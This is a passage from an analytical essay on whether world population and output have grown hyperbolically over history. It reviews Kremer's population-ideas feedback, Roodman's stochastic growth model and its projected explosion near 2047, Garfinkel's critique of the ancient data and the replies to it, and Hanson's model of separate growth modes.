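Archaeologists have looked for the effect of population on technology in smaller societies, where there are more cases, and found mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared ten groups and found that islands with fewer people had simpler fishing and shellfish-gathering tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, across 40 farming and herding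 societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools a society had and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. But an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, also led by Collard, found no effect of population. The risk of food running out predicted their toolkits better. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later count by Collard and co-workers, in which more than two-thirds of such tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

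*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) goes further and rejects the leading models that link population size to cultural complexity. One model, built to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, assumes that young people learn from the most skilled person in the whole population, so a small group is more likely to lose skills by bad luck. The paper points out that people in most small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the effect disappears in simulations where they do. The Tasmanian example is also disputed. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things such as canoes. The same paper reports an experiment in which people built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four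 predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw the work of one predecessor.

This is a problem for the claim that the link between people and ideas holds at every scale, but less of a problem for Kremer's account of the last few thousand years. The largest hunter-gatherer group in Collard's sample had about 12,000 people, and Collard and colleagues suggest that population may start to matter only above roughly that size. The studies also count the tools a society has at one time, while Kremer's model is about how quickly a connected population of millions adds new ones. Still, the evidence from small societies makes the oldest part of his record, when there were few people and little contact between groups, the hardest to explain with his model.

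### More people or richer people

The other half of the loop, from technology to population, is easier to test with many cases. Kremer assumed this link without testing it. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested whether places with better technology before 1500 had more people, higher incomes or both. In a Malthusian economy, places with better technology should have had more people but about the same income per person.

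Their main measure of technology is how long ago people in a country's present territory began farming. Places where farming began earlier tended to have more advanced writing, metalwork and transport in 1 CE and 1000 CE. Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer time since farming began was associated with a 1.1% higher population density, after controlling for soil, latitude, access to water and continent.

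Something else, such as a more skilled population, may have caused both early farming and high density. To address this, Ashraf and Galor use the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region. Natural conditions determined these numbers long before anyone farmed, and they presumably affected density in 1500 only by making an early start possible. The estimated effect on density rises to 2.1% when it is based only on the differences in timing that these numbers explain.

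Income figures exist for far fewer countries: 31 in 1500, 26 in 1000 CE and 29 in 1 CE. Among the 31, a 1% longer history of farming goes with a 1.3% higher population density but only a 0.16% higher income, which is not distinguishable from zero. The pattern is the same for better land, with an effect of 0.58% on density and 0.04% on income. The results for 1000 CE and 1 CE are similar.

This is good evidence that technology mostly produced more people, and weaker evidence that it left income unchanged. With so few countries, the figures for 1500 are also consistent with an effect on income of about 0.4%, a third of the effect on density. The incomes come from Maddison and are partly guesses, so they could reflect a Malthusian view of the past. Maddison denied this, and Ashraf and Galor check by giving more weight to countries with more income data. The results stay broadly the same, although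 a small positive effect on income in 1000 CE becomes marginally significant. Even if better technology raised income modestly, Kremer's loop would still work, because most of the benefit would go into producing more people.

### Pressure, technology by itself and institutions

Scarcity could produce a similar acceleration. The economist Ester Boserup argued that people adopt new methods when their population grows too large for the old ones to feed. In her account, population still drives technology, but through scarcity rather than the number of inventors. Kremer objects that people should then have had less reason to innovate as they became richer, whereas income and the pace of innovation have risen together. Vaesen and colleagues add that crowded people can instead move away, trade or rely more on foods they already eat. The isolated regions are also some evidence against scarcity as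 the main cause. If they began with similar population densities, scarcity should have been similar too, and only the number of people differed.

The two mechanisms are compatible. In *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change*, Klasen and Nestmann (2004) put both the size and the density of population into Kremer's model and argue that this explains the evidence better than size alone. Which mechanism dominated in the past matters little for how fast a loop can run, but it matters for the future, because a rich society with many researchers has plenty of inventors and little scarcity.

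The most direct worry about reverse causation is that technology could have accelerated by itself, with each invention making others easier to find, while population simply followed. Kremer calculates that φ would have to be about 4 to match the population record if the number of people had no effect on technology. Every doubling of technology would then make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up anywhere near that much. Perhaps φ used to be about 4 and has since fallen below 1, but Kremer finds it hard to believe that inventions became less useful to one another just as science became more systematic.

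Institutions are the most serious rival. Jones's model includes the share of output that goes to inventors, which depends on patents, prizes, patrons and secure property in general. He estimates that the world produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. The increase is the product of three factors:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
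| Larger population | 108 |
| Better rewards for inventors | 245 |
| Help from earlier ideas | 4 |

On this accounting, Jones finds that institutions did more than population, but he infers the factor of 245 from a model rather than measuring it. He fixes the inventors' share at 5% of output for the twentieth century and calculates what it must have been in each earlier period for the model to reproduce Kremer's population figures. Anything else that made people more inventive, such as literacy, printing or the scientific method, would therefore be included in the factor. The calculation also sets the share to zero from 500 BCE to 600 CE, which is hard to accept as a description of property rights in a period that includes classical Greece and the Roman Empire. The factor is better understood as everything that raised the number of ideas per person apart from population size and the stock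 of earlier ideas.

Most of the gain from institutions comes in the last step, from the nineteenth century to the twentieth. Up to 1900, population had contributed a factor of 38 and rewards for inventors a factor of 39. So even in Jones's own accounts, the two were about equally important for nearly all of the period when doubling times fell from thousands of years to decades.

Jones then reruns his model without the twentieth-century improvement in rewards. An industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later. Even a version with no changes in institutions has thousands of years of very slow growth followed by a sharp rise. In his model, the loop between people and ideas is enough to produce an acceleration eventually, and institutions largely determine when. Better rewards also produce more new ideas when the population is larger. The model's 3.3 million people in 25,000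 BCE take several hundred years to produce a single new idea, so even a large improvement in rewards would have given them very few more. The same improvement among billions of people gives an enormous number.

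## One accelerating curve and the dispute over ancient data

If a loop of people and ideas drove growth all along, a single formula should describe the whole record, and the industrial revolution should be a steep part of a curve that began thousands of years earlier. In 1960, von Foerster and his two colleagues fitted such a curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the date as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. But the curve had fitted the past well, and Roodman wanted to know whether a version for economic output would hold up under better statistics. He wrote up the result in 2020 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019.

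### A growth formula with shocks

Roodman adds two terms to the formula from the earlier sections:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is GWP. The first term represents the reinvestment of output. The constant δ comes out negative when he fits the model, so it acts as depreciation. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. They arrive continuously, and each one changes the size of the economy from which all later growth starts.

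As in his model with four inputs, depreciation creates a threshold size below which an economy shrinks and above which its growth speeds up. Starting size would determine the outcome if there were no shocks, but shocks can push a small economy above the threshold or a larger one below it.

He made the typical shock to the growth rate proportional to y^(B/2) because this makes the equation solvable. If we track x = y^(−B) instead of y, the model becomes one that finance economists already use, and infinite output corresponds to x reaching zero. The model then gives an exact probability distribution for output at any later date, given output now. But a single parameter, B, controls both the acceleration and how shocks scale with output, and he warns that this may misstate how random history was.

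To fit the model, he predicts each observation from the one before. For example, he compares actual output in 1820 with the distribution the model predicts from output in 1700. He chooses the parameters that make the whole series of observations most probable. He gives older figures less weight, in line with the HYDE error ranges, so the figure for 10,000 BCE counts about a third as much as a modern one.

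### What is wrong with an ordinary fit

Kremer had estimated B with a standard regression. He related the growth rate over each interval in his table to the population at the start of the interval, and treated the remainder as random error. Roodman objects that this model can't be right for intervals of different lengths at once.

Suppose B = 1, and an economy of size 100 normally grows by 10% in a decade. It reaches 110, grows by 11% in the next decade, and ends at 122.1. If a lucky shock adds 20 percentage points to growth in the first decade, the economy reaches 130, grows by 13%, and ends at 146.9. With an equally large unlucky shock, it falls to 90, grows by 9%, and ends at 98.1. The lucky economy finishes 24.8 above the normal path and the unlucky one 24.0 below it. With exponential growth, the two gaps would be equal.

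The difference is small after two decades, but over centuries it puts a few lucky paths far ahead of the rest. An ordinary regression doesn't account for this, because it assumes the same kind of symmetrical error for a decade as for a millennium. A millennium of growth contains a hundred decades of shocks that have fed into one another, so if the regression's assumptions hold for decades, they can't also hold for centuries.

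To see how much this matters, he generated artificial histories from his own model, sampled them at the same uneven spacing as the real data, and estimated B both ways. The estimates from the ordinary regression had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for his method, and were slightly too high on average. The test was bound to favour his method, since the histories came from the model it assumes, but it does show that an ordinary regression can be far off even when growth works the way Kremer thought.

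### What the fit gives

The preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950. It gives an estimate for B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When Roodman runs the model forward from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, a date with a standard error of 8 years. The chance that a path never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because he suspects that growth worked differently before people had language, and because the older figures are very speculative. He uses one observation per decade because annual data contain booms and recessions that soon reverse, and the model would treat those reversals as weak long-run growth. Other choices change the results as follows.

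| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Ancient figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Ancient figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Starting in one million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Starting in one million BCE, annual data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B is well above zero in every row. On the full series, Roodman also tested a version in which the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and he rejects it at any usual level of significance. So the record doesn't look like exponential growth with noise. This isn't a very demanding test, though, because hardly anyone thinks the world economy has grown at one constant rate since the Stone Age.

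The rows for lowered and raised figures test whether errors in the ancient data could drive the result. To lower the figures, he cuts the oldest to 37% of their original values and more recent ones by less. To raise them, he multiplies the oldest by 2.7. The result barely changes, which is reassuring if all the old estimates are wrong in the same direction. The test is much less informative about a mistake that affects only one date, such as 1 CE. Such a mistake would make growth look too fast on one side of the date and too slow on the other, which could create or hide an acceleration.

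The last two rows give reason to doubt the projected dates. With data up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047, so the projected explosion got only three years closer in that time. With De Long's series, the median year has already passed.

Under some simplifying assumptions, an estimate of 0.55 for B implies that investing a given amount of output in new technology has improved technology by roughly the same absolute amount throughout the last twelve thousand years. If ideas have become harder to find in this sense, the change is too recent to show up in the long record.

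### Where it fails

If the model were right, each new observation would fall at a random point in its predicted range, with no pattern from one to the next. Roodman tested this at fourteen dates, each time refitting the model to earlier data only. Output was above the 90th percentile of the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, even though the later fits included the growth of the preceding decades. Under the model, the chance of three results in a row that high anywhere among the fourteen dates is only about 1%. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

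The model underestimates growth when the speedup was fastest but overestimates it after the speedup stopped. Its predictions have been too high since 1960, and all four observations since 1990 fall below them. At B = 0.55, a median explosion 28 years after 2019 implies growth of roughly 6.5% a year in 2019, while actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

The fit looks better over the whole record. Actual output since 10,000 BCE mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. But this is a weak test, because the paths take off anywhere from before 3000 BCE to after 5000 CE, and he chose the parameters to match the same data.

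A well-known kind of graph also makes the record look almost perfectly regular. It plots output against the number of years left until 2047, with both on logarithmic scales, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. Much of this regularity comes from the scale. A delay of 500 years around 5000 BCE would change a point's distance from 2047 by only 7%, so the graph can hide very large departures from the trend in ancient times.

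The model does worst when it starts in one million BCE. Fitted to the full series, it gives a 0.978 chance that growth never takes off. Output exploded in only one of 99 simulated histories and never escaped decline in the rest. This is because, with Roodman's estimates, reinvestment covers depreciation only when annual output is above roughly $80 million, and he puts output in one million BCE at $50 million. By 10,000 BCE output was about twenty times that threshold, and in the preferred fit a path starting there has less than one chance in a billion of never exploding.

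He offers two readings of the 0.978. Either humanity was very lucky, and only lucky worlds contain people who can fit models to their past, or the model is missing something important, which he thinks it surely is. It has a single variable, so it can't represent the Malthusian balance between population and income that kept growth slow for so long. The same problem appears when he applies the model to income per person. The long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise produces a B of 1.7, and in the median simulation income per person becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

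For population alone, B is close to its value for output and only about half of Kremer's 1.03. The median year of explosion moves to 2175, presumably because the recent fall in birth rates makes growth look much more random.

### Steady growth as an assumption

A model with these failures, and with infinite output in 2047, would be easy to dismiss if economists had a good theory of why growth should be steady. Roodman argues that they don't. Take an economy in which

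output = A × K,

where A is technology and K stands for all the ordinary inputs together, such as equipment, people and skills. Doubling K doubles output. Suppose that a fixed share of output goes into each. New K per year is then a share of A × K, so as a proportion of the existing K it depends only on A. Likewise, the growth rate of A depends only on K:

growth rate of K = (share × A) − depreciation,

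growth rate of A = (share × K) − depreciation.

K can grow at a constant rate only while technology (A) is constant. But A is constant only at one value of K, where new ideas exactly replace lost ones, and a growing K immediately leaves that value. So the only steady state is zero growth. Even this is unstable, because slightly more K makes A grow, which makes K grow faster, and so on, while slightly less K sets off a decline.

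Roodman proves the same thing for a more general class of models. Steady output is unstable whenever better technology raises output, as long as the ordinary inputs together have constant returns and technology affects how easily people find new ideas but not how easily they build equipment or raise children.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming fixed growth rates for technology and the workforce. Only capital responds to output, and each extra machine adds less than the one before, so an economy that builds too many machines slows down. Growth settles at the rate assumed for technology and the workforce. Fixing these rates was sensible for explaining a few decades of stable growth in rich countries, but it is harder to defend over ten thousand years, when little could have grown independently of output.

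Jones has suggested population growth as the most natural source of a constant growth rate, since it is rooted in biology. But population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Roodman therefore finds the steady growth of the last two centuries more puzzling than the earlier acceleration.

This is a good answer to the objection that accelerating growth is theoretically strange. But it isn't evidence that the ancient economy accelerated, and it assumes that investment shares stay fixed however much the world changes, which Roodman lists among the model's weaknesses. Instability can also lead to collapse. In another simulation, he adds a natural resource that renews itself slowly and that production uses up. Output takes off, then falls to zero as the resource runs down. He concludes that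 the human system is probably less stable than the last two centuries suggest, whether or not the next big change is upward.

### How much of the ancient record is evidence

Less than three months after Roodman's paper, the researcher Ben Garfinkel criticized the data behind such curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The paper examines Kremer's claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up enormously in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he found almost no sign that this speedup continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well.

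Much of the problem is that the oldest figures contain very little information. McEvedy and Jones, who supplied most of the ancient figures, were open about this, writing in a passage Roodman quotes that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

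Some of the figures also have a model of population built into them. A compiler who has no census might estimate how many people a type of farming could feed, then draw a plausible path between two dates. A curve fitted to the result partly reflects the compiler's assumptions about how populations grow. Roodman left the HYDE population estimates out of his series because they fill gaps with interpolated values that would look like extra evidence. But he also filled gaps, by assuming that income moved with population before 1500.

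In Kremer's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. The 1 CE figure is a guess, and the next table shows how much the average doubling times change if we vary only that figure.

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Average doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Average doubling time, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
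| 232 (HYDE's central estimate) | 1,710 years | 1,720 years |
| 255 (Kremer's figure plus 50%) | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

Growth speeds up after 1 CE if we use Kremer's population estimate for that year, but not if we use HYDE's, and it slows down if the estimate is slightly higher than HYDE's. HYDE's range for that year is 58 to 406 million, so we can't tell from the data which of these happened.

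Garfinkel also ran his own regressions on population. He started in 10,000 BCE, added one observation at a time, and re-estimated B at each step. B does not become significantly greater than zero until around 1750. When he gives more weight to longer intervals, B is significantly positive for most of the record, but this result depends almost entirely on one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until about the industrial revolution. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before industrialization, an exponential curve fits better than one with B = 1.

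A regression that includes the industrial revolution will give a positive B, whatever happened before. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth until 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. The growth rate in that world rises once, with no feedback from the size of the economy, yet the regression would still show larger economies growing faster. So Kremer's estimate of B near 1 on the full record doesn't distinguish his theory from a single jump in the growth rate.

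This seems right, but the regressions on earlier data don't support exponential growth either. For data up to 1700, Garfinkel's range for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both slight deceleration and strong acceleration. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes only 71% as long as the one before. He concludes much the same, and says these results hardly affect his views because the data are too poor.

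Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers can radiocarbon-date the human remains, charcoal and other deposits found in a region, and use the number from each period as a rough guide to population. Many of the resulting graphs show a sharp burst of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat stretch or a decline. That looks more like a series of steps than a smooth curve. However, Garfinkel relied on the published graphs and did not statistically analyze the underlying data.

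Genetic data were less useful. Geneticists can estimate "effective population size", roughly the number of breeding individuals that would produce the observed genetic diversity. A commenter pointed out that this estimate can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one farming people wipes out and replaces its neighbours. Garfinkel accepted that it is probably weak evidence about growth in total population.

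Even perfect figures for total output could fail to show that technology was speeding up. The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion, notes that an invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the sector it improves. A large advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. So the lack of a clear trend in output before 1500 doesn't rule out that technology had been speeding up for centuries before output did.

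### The replies

In the longest reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures from 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thinks dropping them removes one piece of support for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, because growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve would predict. The remaining evidence is a large speedup over the very long run and another after 1500, where the data are better.

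He also objects to the alternative, a history of three exponential periods. That model needs a growth rate for each period and a date for each switch, and a model with that many adjustable numbers will fit almost anything fairly well. This one still fits the period after 1500 badly, because the growth rate kept rising for centuries instead of jumping once. He thinks people take the three periods seriously mainly because of the traditional story of two revolutions, which rests on the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel distrusts.

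Garfinkel replies that the centuries after 1500 can't settle the matter, because everyone agrees that growth rose then, and the theories are meant to explain that rise. A transition could easily take a few hundred years and need not look like a clean switch between two exponentials. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks each earlier era was most likely messy, with a rough limit on how fast its economies could grow.

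They disagree about the radiocarbon graphs in a similar way. Christiano notes that the supposed turning point comes at a different time and has a different cause in each region. He says that in his experiments with random growth models, individual runs often looked like two unrelated curves joined together, even when the underlying process was continuous. He also doubts that the counts are reliable while people are changing how they live, since a settled village leaves different remains from a camp, so a burst in the counts around the start of farming might partly reflect more durable rubbish.

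Roodman also replied, and mostly sided with Christiano. His most important point was that Garfinkel had argued mainly against the wrong value, B = 1, which means growth in strict proportion to size. Growth is superexponential for any B above zero, and the formula still reaches infinity. Rejecting B = 1 therefore shows that Kremer's simple model is wrong about the speed of the acceleration, but doesn't show whether there was any acceleration. Roodman's own estimate of B, 0.55, would also reject B = 1.

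The distinction is easy to miss by eye. AI Impacts plotted De Long's series and described growth rates as rising roughly linearly with the size of the economy, which would make B about 1. Roodman's fit to De Long's figures since 10,000 BCE gives a B of 0.52. Both values imply that growth accelerated, but they lead to very different futures.

Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had begun by testing B = 1 and only partly rewritten his document around B > 0. He also accepted a second complaint, that he had never said what would count against the claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to size. Roodman argued that any curve can fit any history if an unexplained error term is added, so comparing how well two curves fit requires a stated theory of the errors. Garfinkel then offered a test of the claim. If it is true, an estimate of B based on accurate population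 data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the noise should not be significantly below 0.5.

That is a fair test, but nobody has data good enough to run it. Roodman concedes that the figures are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal argument. He also finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. The two therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ mainly on how much to trust a simple curve when the evidence can't confirm or refute it.

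### Could China have been next?

In a later comment, Garfinkel also argues from geography that the industrial revolution was too local to be part of a longer trend. Britain and its neighbours produced most of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times Britain's population and similarly advanced technology, made little progress in the same period. If population size had been the main cause, a small country at the edge of Eurasia would be an unlikely place for the takeoff.

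Kremer's model can account for some of this, because it describes the connected world and allows ideas to cross borders. One participant in the discussion pointed out that random shocks in models like Roodman's shift the date of takeoff by about 500 years. Europe taking off a few centuries before China would then be within normal random variation. By some estimates, China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which looks like the start of an acceleration.

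But maize and potatoes from the Americas seem to have caused most of that growth, because farmers could plant them on land unsuited to rice or wheat. Estimates cited in the same discussion suggest that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and that income per person fell by about a quarter. Most economic historians don't think China was close to an industrial revolution. So the population figures can show a speedup that involved little new technology, and part of the world's growth after 1500 probably came from this single exchange of crops. The critics' argument here is stronger than their argument about the regressions.

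The argument against a single curve is weaker if it shows only that the timing was accidental. A feedback loop that was bound to take off somewhere could still have taken off in Britain for local reasons. To rule out such a loop, one would have to show that growth would have stayed slow indefinitely without those local reasons, which is hard to do from the history of one planet.

### If we discard everything before 1500

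The long-run speedup is evident even without any estimates of population or output before 1500. There were about 425 million people in 1500, and our species is roughly 300,000 years old. Even if it began with just two people, it needed only 28 doublings to reach that number, or one every 11,000 years on average. By the 1960s, population was doubling in 34 years, about 300 times faster. If the estimate for 1500 is wrong by a factor of two, the number of doublings changes by one.

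We also still have an acceleration that lasted for centuries. In Kremer's table, the doubling time of population falls from 280 years in 1500 to 34 in 1960, which gives a B of about 1.1. This is higher than Roodman's estimate for the whole record, but it covers only the period when everyone agrees growth sped up, and crops from the Americas contributed to the early part of that speedup.

Without the ancient data, we would lose the evidence that growth was already accelerating between the start of farming and 1500. We could no longer tell whether the slow average growth rate reflects a gradual speedup, a jump around the start of farming, or long stretches of no growth with occasional bursts and collapses. We would also lose the narrow standard error on B and any reason to treat 2047 as more than the output of a formula. This loss is modest for Christiano, because he expects accelerations to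 come on a timescale set by doublings, and in Roodman's series more than half of the doublings since 10,000 BCE came after 1500. The loss is far greater for someone who expects accelerations to come at random through calendar time.

In the Cold Takes note, Karnofsky calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. He suspects that perfect information would show some periods of feedback-driven acceleration and others that look like separate growth modes. If better data ruled out the curve, he would want a new extrapolation to replace Roodman's, and he guesses that the new one would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century. Garfinkel is more sceptical about the curve but doesn't think that rejecting it lets us predict the future safely. He writes that someone fully convinced that growth had jumped twice could reasonably ask how likely at least one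 more jump is, and that the answer, depending on the prior, should be above 50%.

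## Growth as a few separate jumps

In 2000, Robin Hanson treated the history of world output as a sequence of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, and asked what the next mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. He used De Long's preferred output series, but replaced the figures from before 10,000 BCE with newer estimates based partly on genetics. These put the population at about 10,000 in two million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

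### How a small fast sector takes over

An economy's growth can speed up even when each sector grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing sector becomes a larger share of output. Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector produces one unit a year and doubles every 15 years. At first the new sector is too small to matter, and total output grows by 0.08% a year. After 75 years the new sector produces 32 units, and total growth is 0.2%. After 150 years the two sectors are nearly the same size, and growth is 2.3%. After 225 years growth is 4.6%, and it stays close to the new sector's own rate from then on.

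Many things grow faster than the economy as a whole, but Hanson thinks they almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them. A new mode is the rare exception that changes the economy enough to keep growing faster. He suggests that a mode may need a minimum size, density or level of technology before it can start, which would explain why people didn't adopt it earlier.

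In a plain sum like this one, the two sectors have no effect on each other. Hanson also tries a more flexible formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is a substitution parameter that controls how sharp the transition is. If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, and growth switches almost instantly from the old rate to the new one. If a is close to zero, growth drifts from one rate to the other over a long time.

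This works because the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the ratio of the new mode's weight to the old one's is (y/x)^a. When a is small, y has to become enormously larger than x before the new mode gets most of the weight. The modes compete when a is large, as hunting and farming do for land, and complement each other when a is small, as when better farming frees workers for factories.

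### Two fits to the same history

The table shows both of Hanson's fits, from his May 2000 revision. He includes brain size as a possible earlier mode, although it isn't a measure of output.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum (years) | Becomes largest | Doubling time, flexible version (years) | Becomes largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million | 550 million BCE | 34 million | 550 million BCE |
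| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 224,000 | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| No clear meaning | 58 | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

The plain sum of modes differs from the data by 1.8% on average, and the flexible version by 1.7%. The best hyperbolic curve differs by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favors the modes, because each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbolic curve has only two or three.

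Hanson says that the 58-year term is hard to interpret and seems to be there only to let the sum describe a slow transition. The fit is visibly much worse without it. The flexible version allows for a slow transition through the parameter *a*, which he estimates at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry.

Suppose we measure each transition from when growth has moved a tenth of the way to its new rate to when it has moved nine-tenths. With these values, the farming transition takes about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings at the farming rate. The industrial transition takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 doublings at the industrial rate, and is only half complete in 2020. So in the version Hanson prefers, the world has never reached the industrial mode's growth rate. Growth has been climbing towards that rate since about 1800, and the 6.3-year doubling time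 is an extrapolation.

This makes the model much closer to a smooth curve than it first appears. Both show continuous acceleration over the two centuries with the best data, and they differ mainly in whether that acceleration levels off.

The late date also makes "industry" an odd name for the new mode, since much of today's non-farming economy would belong to the old one. Hanson therefore looks for things that were growing at about the new rate before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers has doubled every ten years. He tentatively suggests that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The evidence for this is thin, because anyone who looks through enough series will probably find a few with the right doubling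 time.

### Projecting the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson treats the ratios between past doubling times as a sample of what the next ratio could be. In his preferred version, hunters grew about 150 times as fast as animal brains had, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives possible doubling times for the next mode of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

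The plain sum counts the 58-year term as a mode, which gives four ratios of about 150, 270, 15 and 4. Dividing 15 years by these gives 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years. The two longest times come from the 58-year term, which Hanson can't interpret. If we skip that term and compare industry directly with farming, the ratio is 57 and the range is about three weeks to three months.

Hanson calls the estimate from his preferred version "remarkably precise", but it depends heavily on his 6.3-year doubling time for industry. That figure enters the calculation twice, once as the number he divides and once in the ratio between farming and industry. If industry's doubling time is really 20 years, which is close to the present pace of the world economy, the same method gives estimates of about four weeks, seven weeks and five months.

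The date of the next jump is even less certain. Hanson estimates it by assuming that output doubles a similar number of times in each mode. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming, which would put the end of the industrial mode in 1996 or 1976, both before he wrote. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072. Counting doublings of the dominant term rather than of total output gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

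The forecast has changed several times. The earliest version is in Hanson's short announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). Finney's mailing-list post *Robin Hanson* (2004) reproduces an essay from the same year, and Hanson restated the forecast in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Year | Next doubling time | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
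| 2000 (preferred version) | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | "Already overdue", or about 2075 |

The big change between 1998 and 2000 reflects a different choice of model. The 2008 range of a week to a month doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. IEEE Spectrum gives a current doubling time of 15 years and past speedups of 60- to 250-fold, which imply three weeks to three months. The same speedups give roughly a week to a month with the six-year figure.

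Hanson seems to have become slightly more careful about how likely the jump is. In the May 2000 text, he wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in the later version of the paper, as Cold Takes quotes it, he wrote "could see". Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

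### How the forecasts have done

In Hanson's test on data up to 1900, the plain sum came close to the actual growth of the twentieth century. The preferred version fell well short, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concludes that such fits predict growth rates better than dates. However, a stable estimate may still be wrong. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, and the world has never grown nearly that fast.

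The years since 2000 are a better test, because Hanson had no data on them. His preferred version has the world only halfway through the transition, so it doesn't predict a 6.3-year doubling time yet. But output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas his parameters imply 2.7-fold growth and the plain sum implies 2.4-fold.

Some of the gap comes from the data, because De Long's preferred series includes the fourfold boost for new kinds of goods since 1800. If that boost built up evenly and continued after 2000, it would add about 0.7 percentage points a year, and output would have grown about 2.3-fold by 2019. By that measure, the plain sum was quite close, while the preferred version was still too high.

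The preferred version has also been fitting the data less well over time. It implies growth of almost 6% a year by 2025, but the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) puts growth at about 3.4% in 2024–25 and describes growth as steady but uneven across countries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that the world economy has doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, which is slower than either of his fits. He now expects a falling population to bring innovation almost to a halt for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first.

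### Are the breaks real?

With so few past transitions, the evidence for each one matters a lot. The evidence for the hunting mode is three rough population estimates. Population doubled about every 220,000 years between the first two and about every 250,000 years between the last two, so a constant growth rate fits them well. But they can't show what happened in between, which could have included many bursts and collapses. Hanson quotes the study that supplied the older figures, which says only that it "cannot reject exponential growth".

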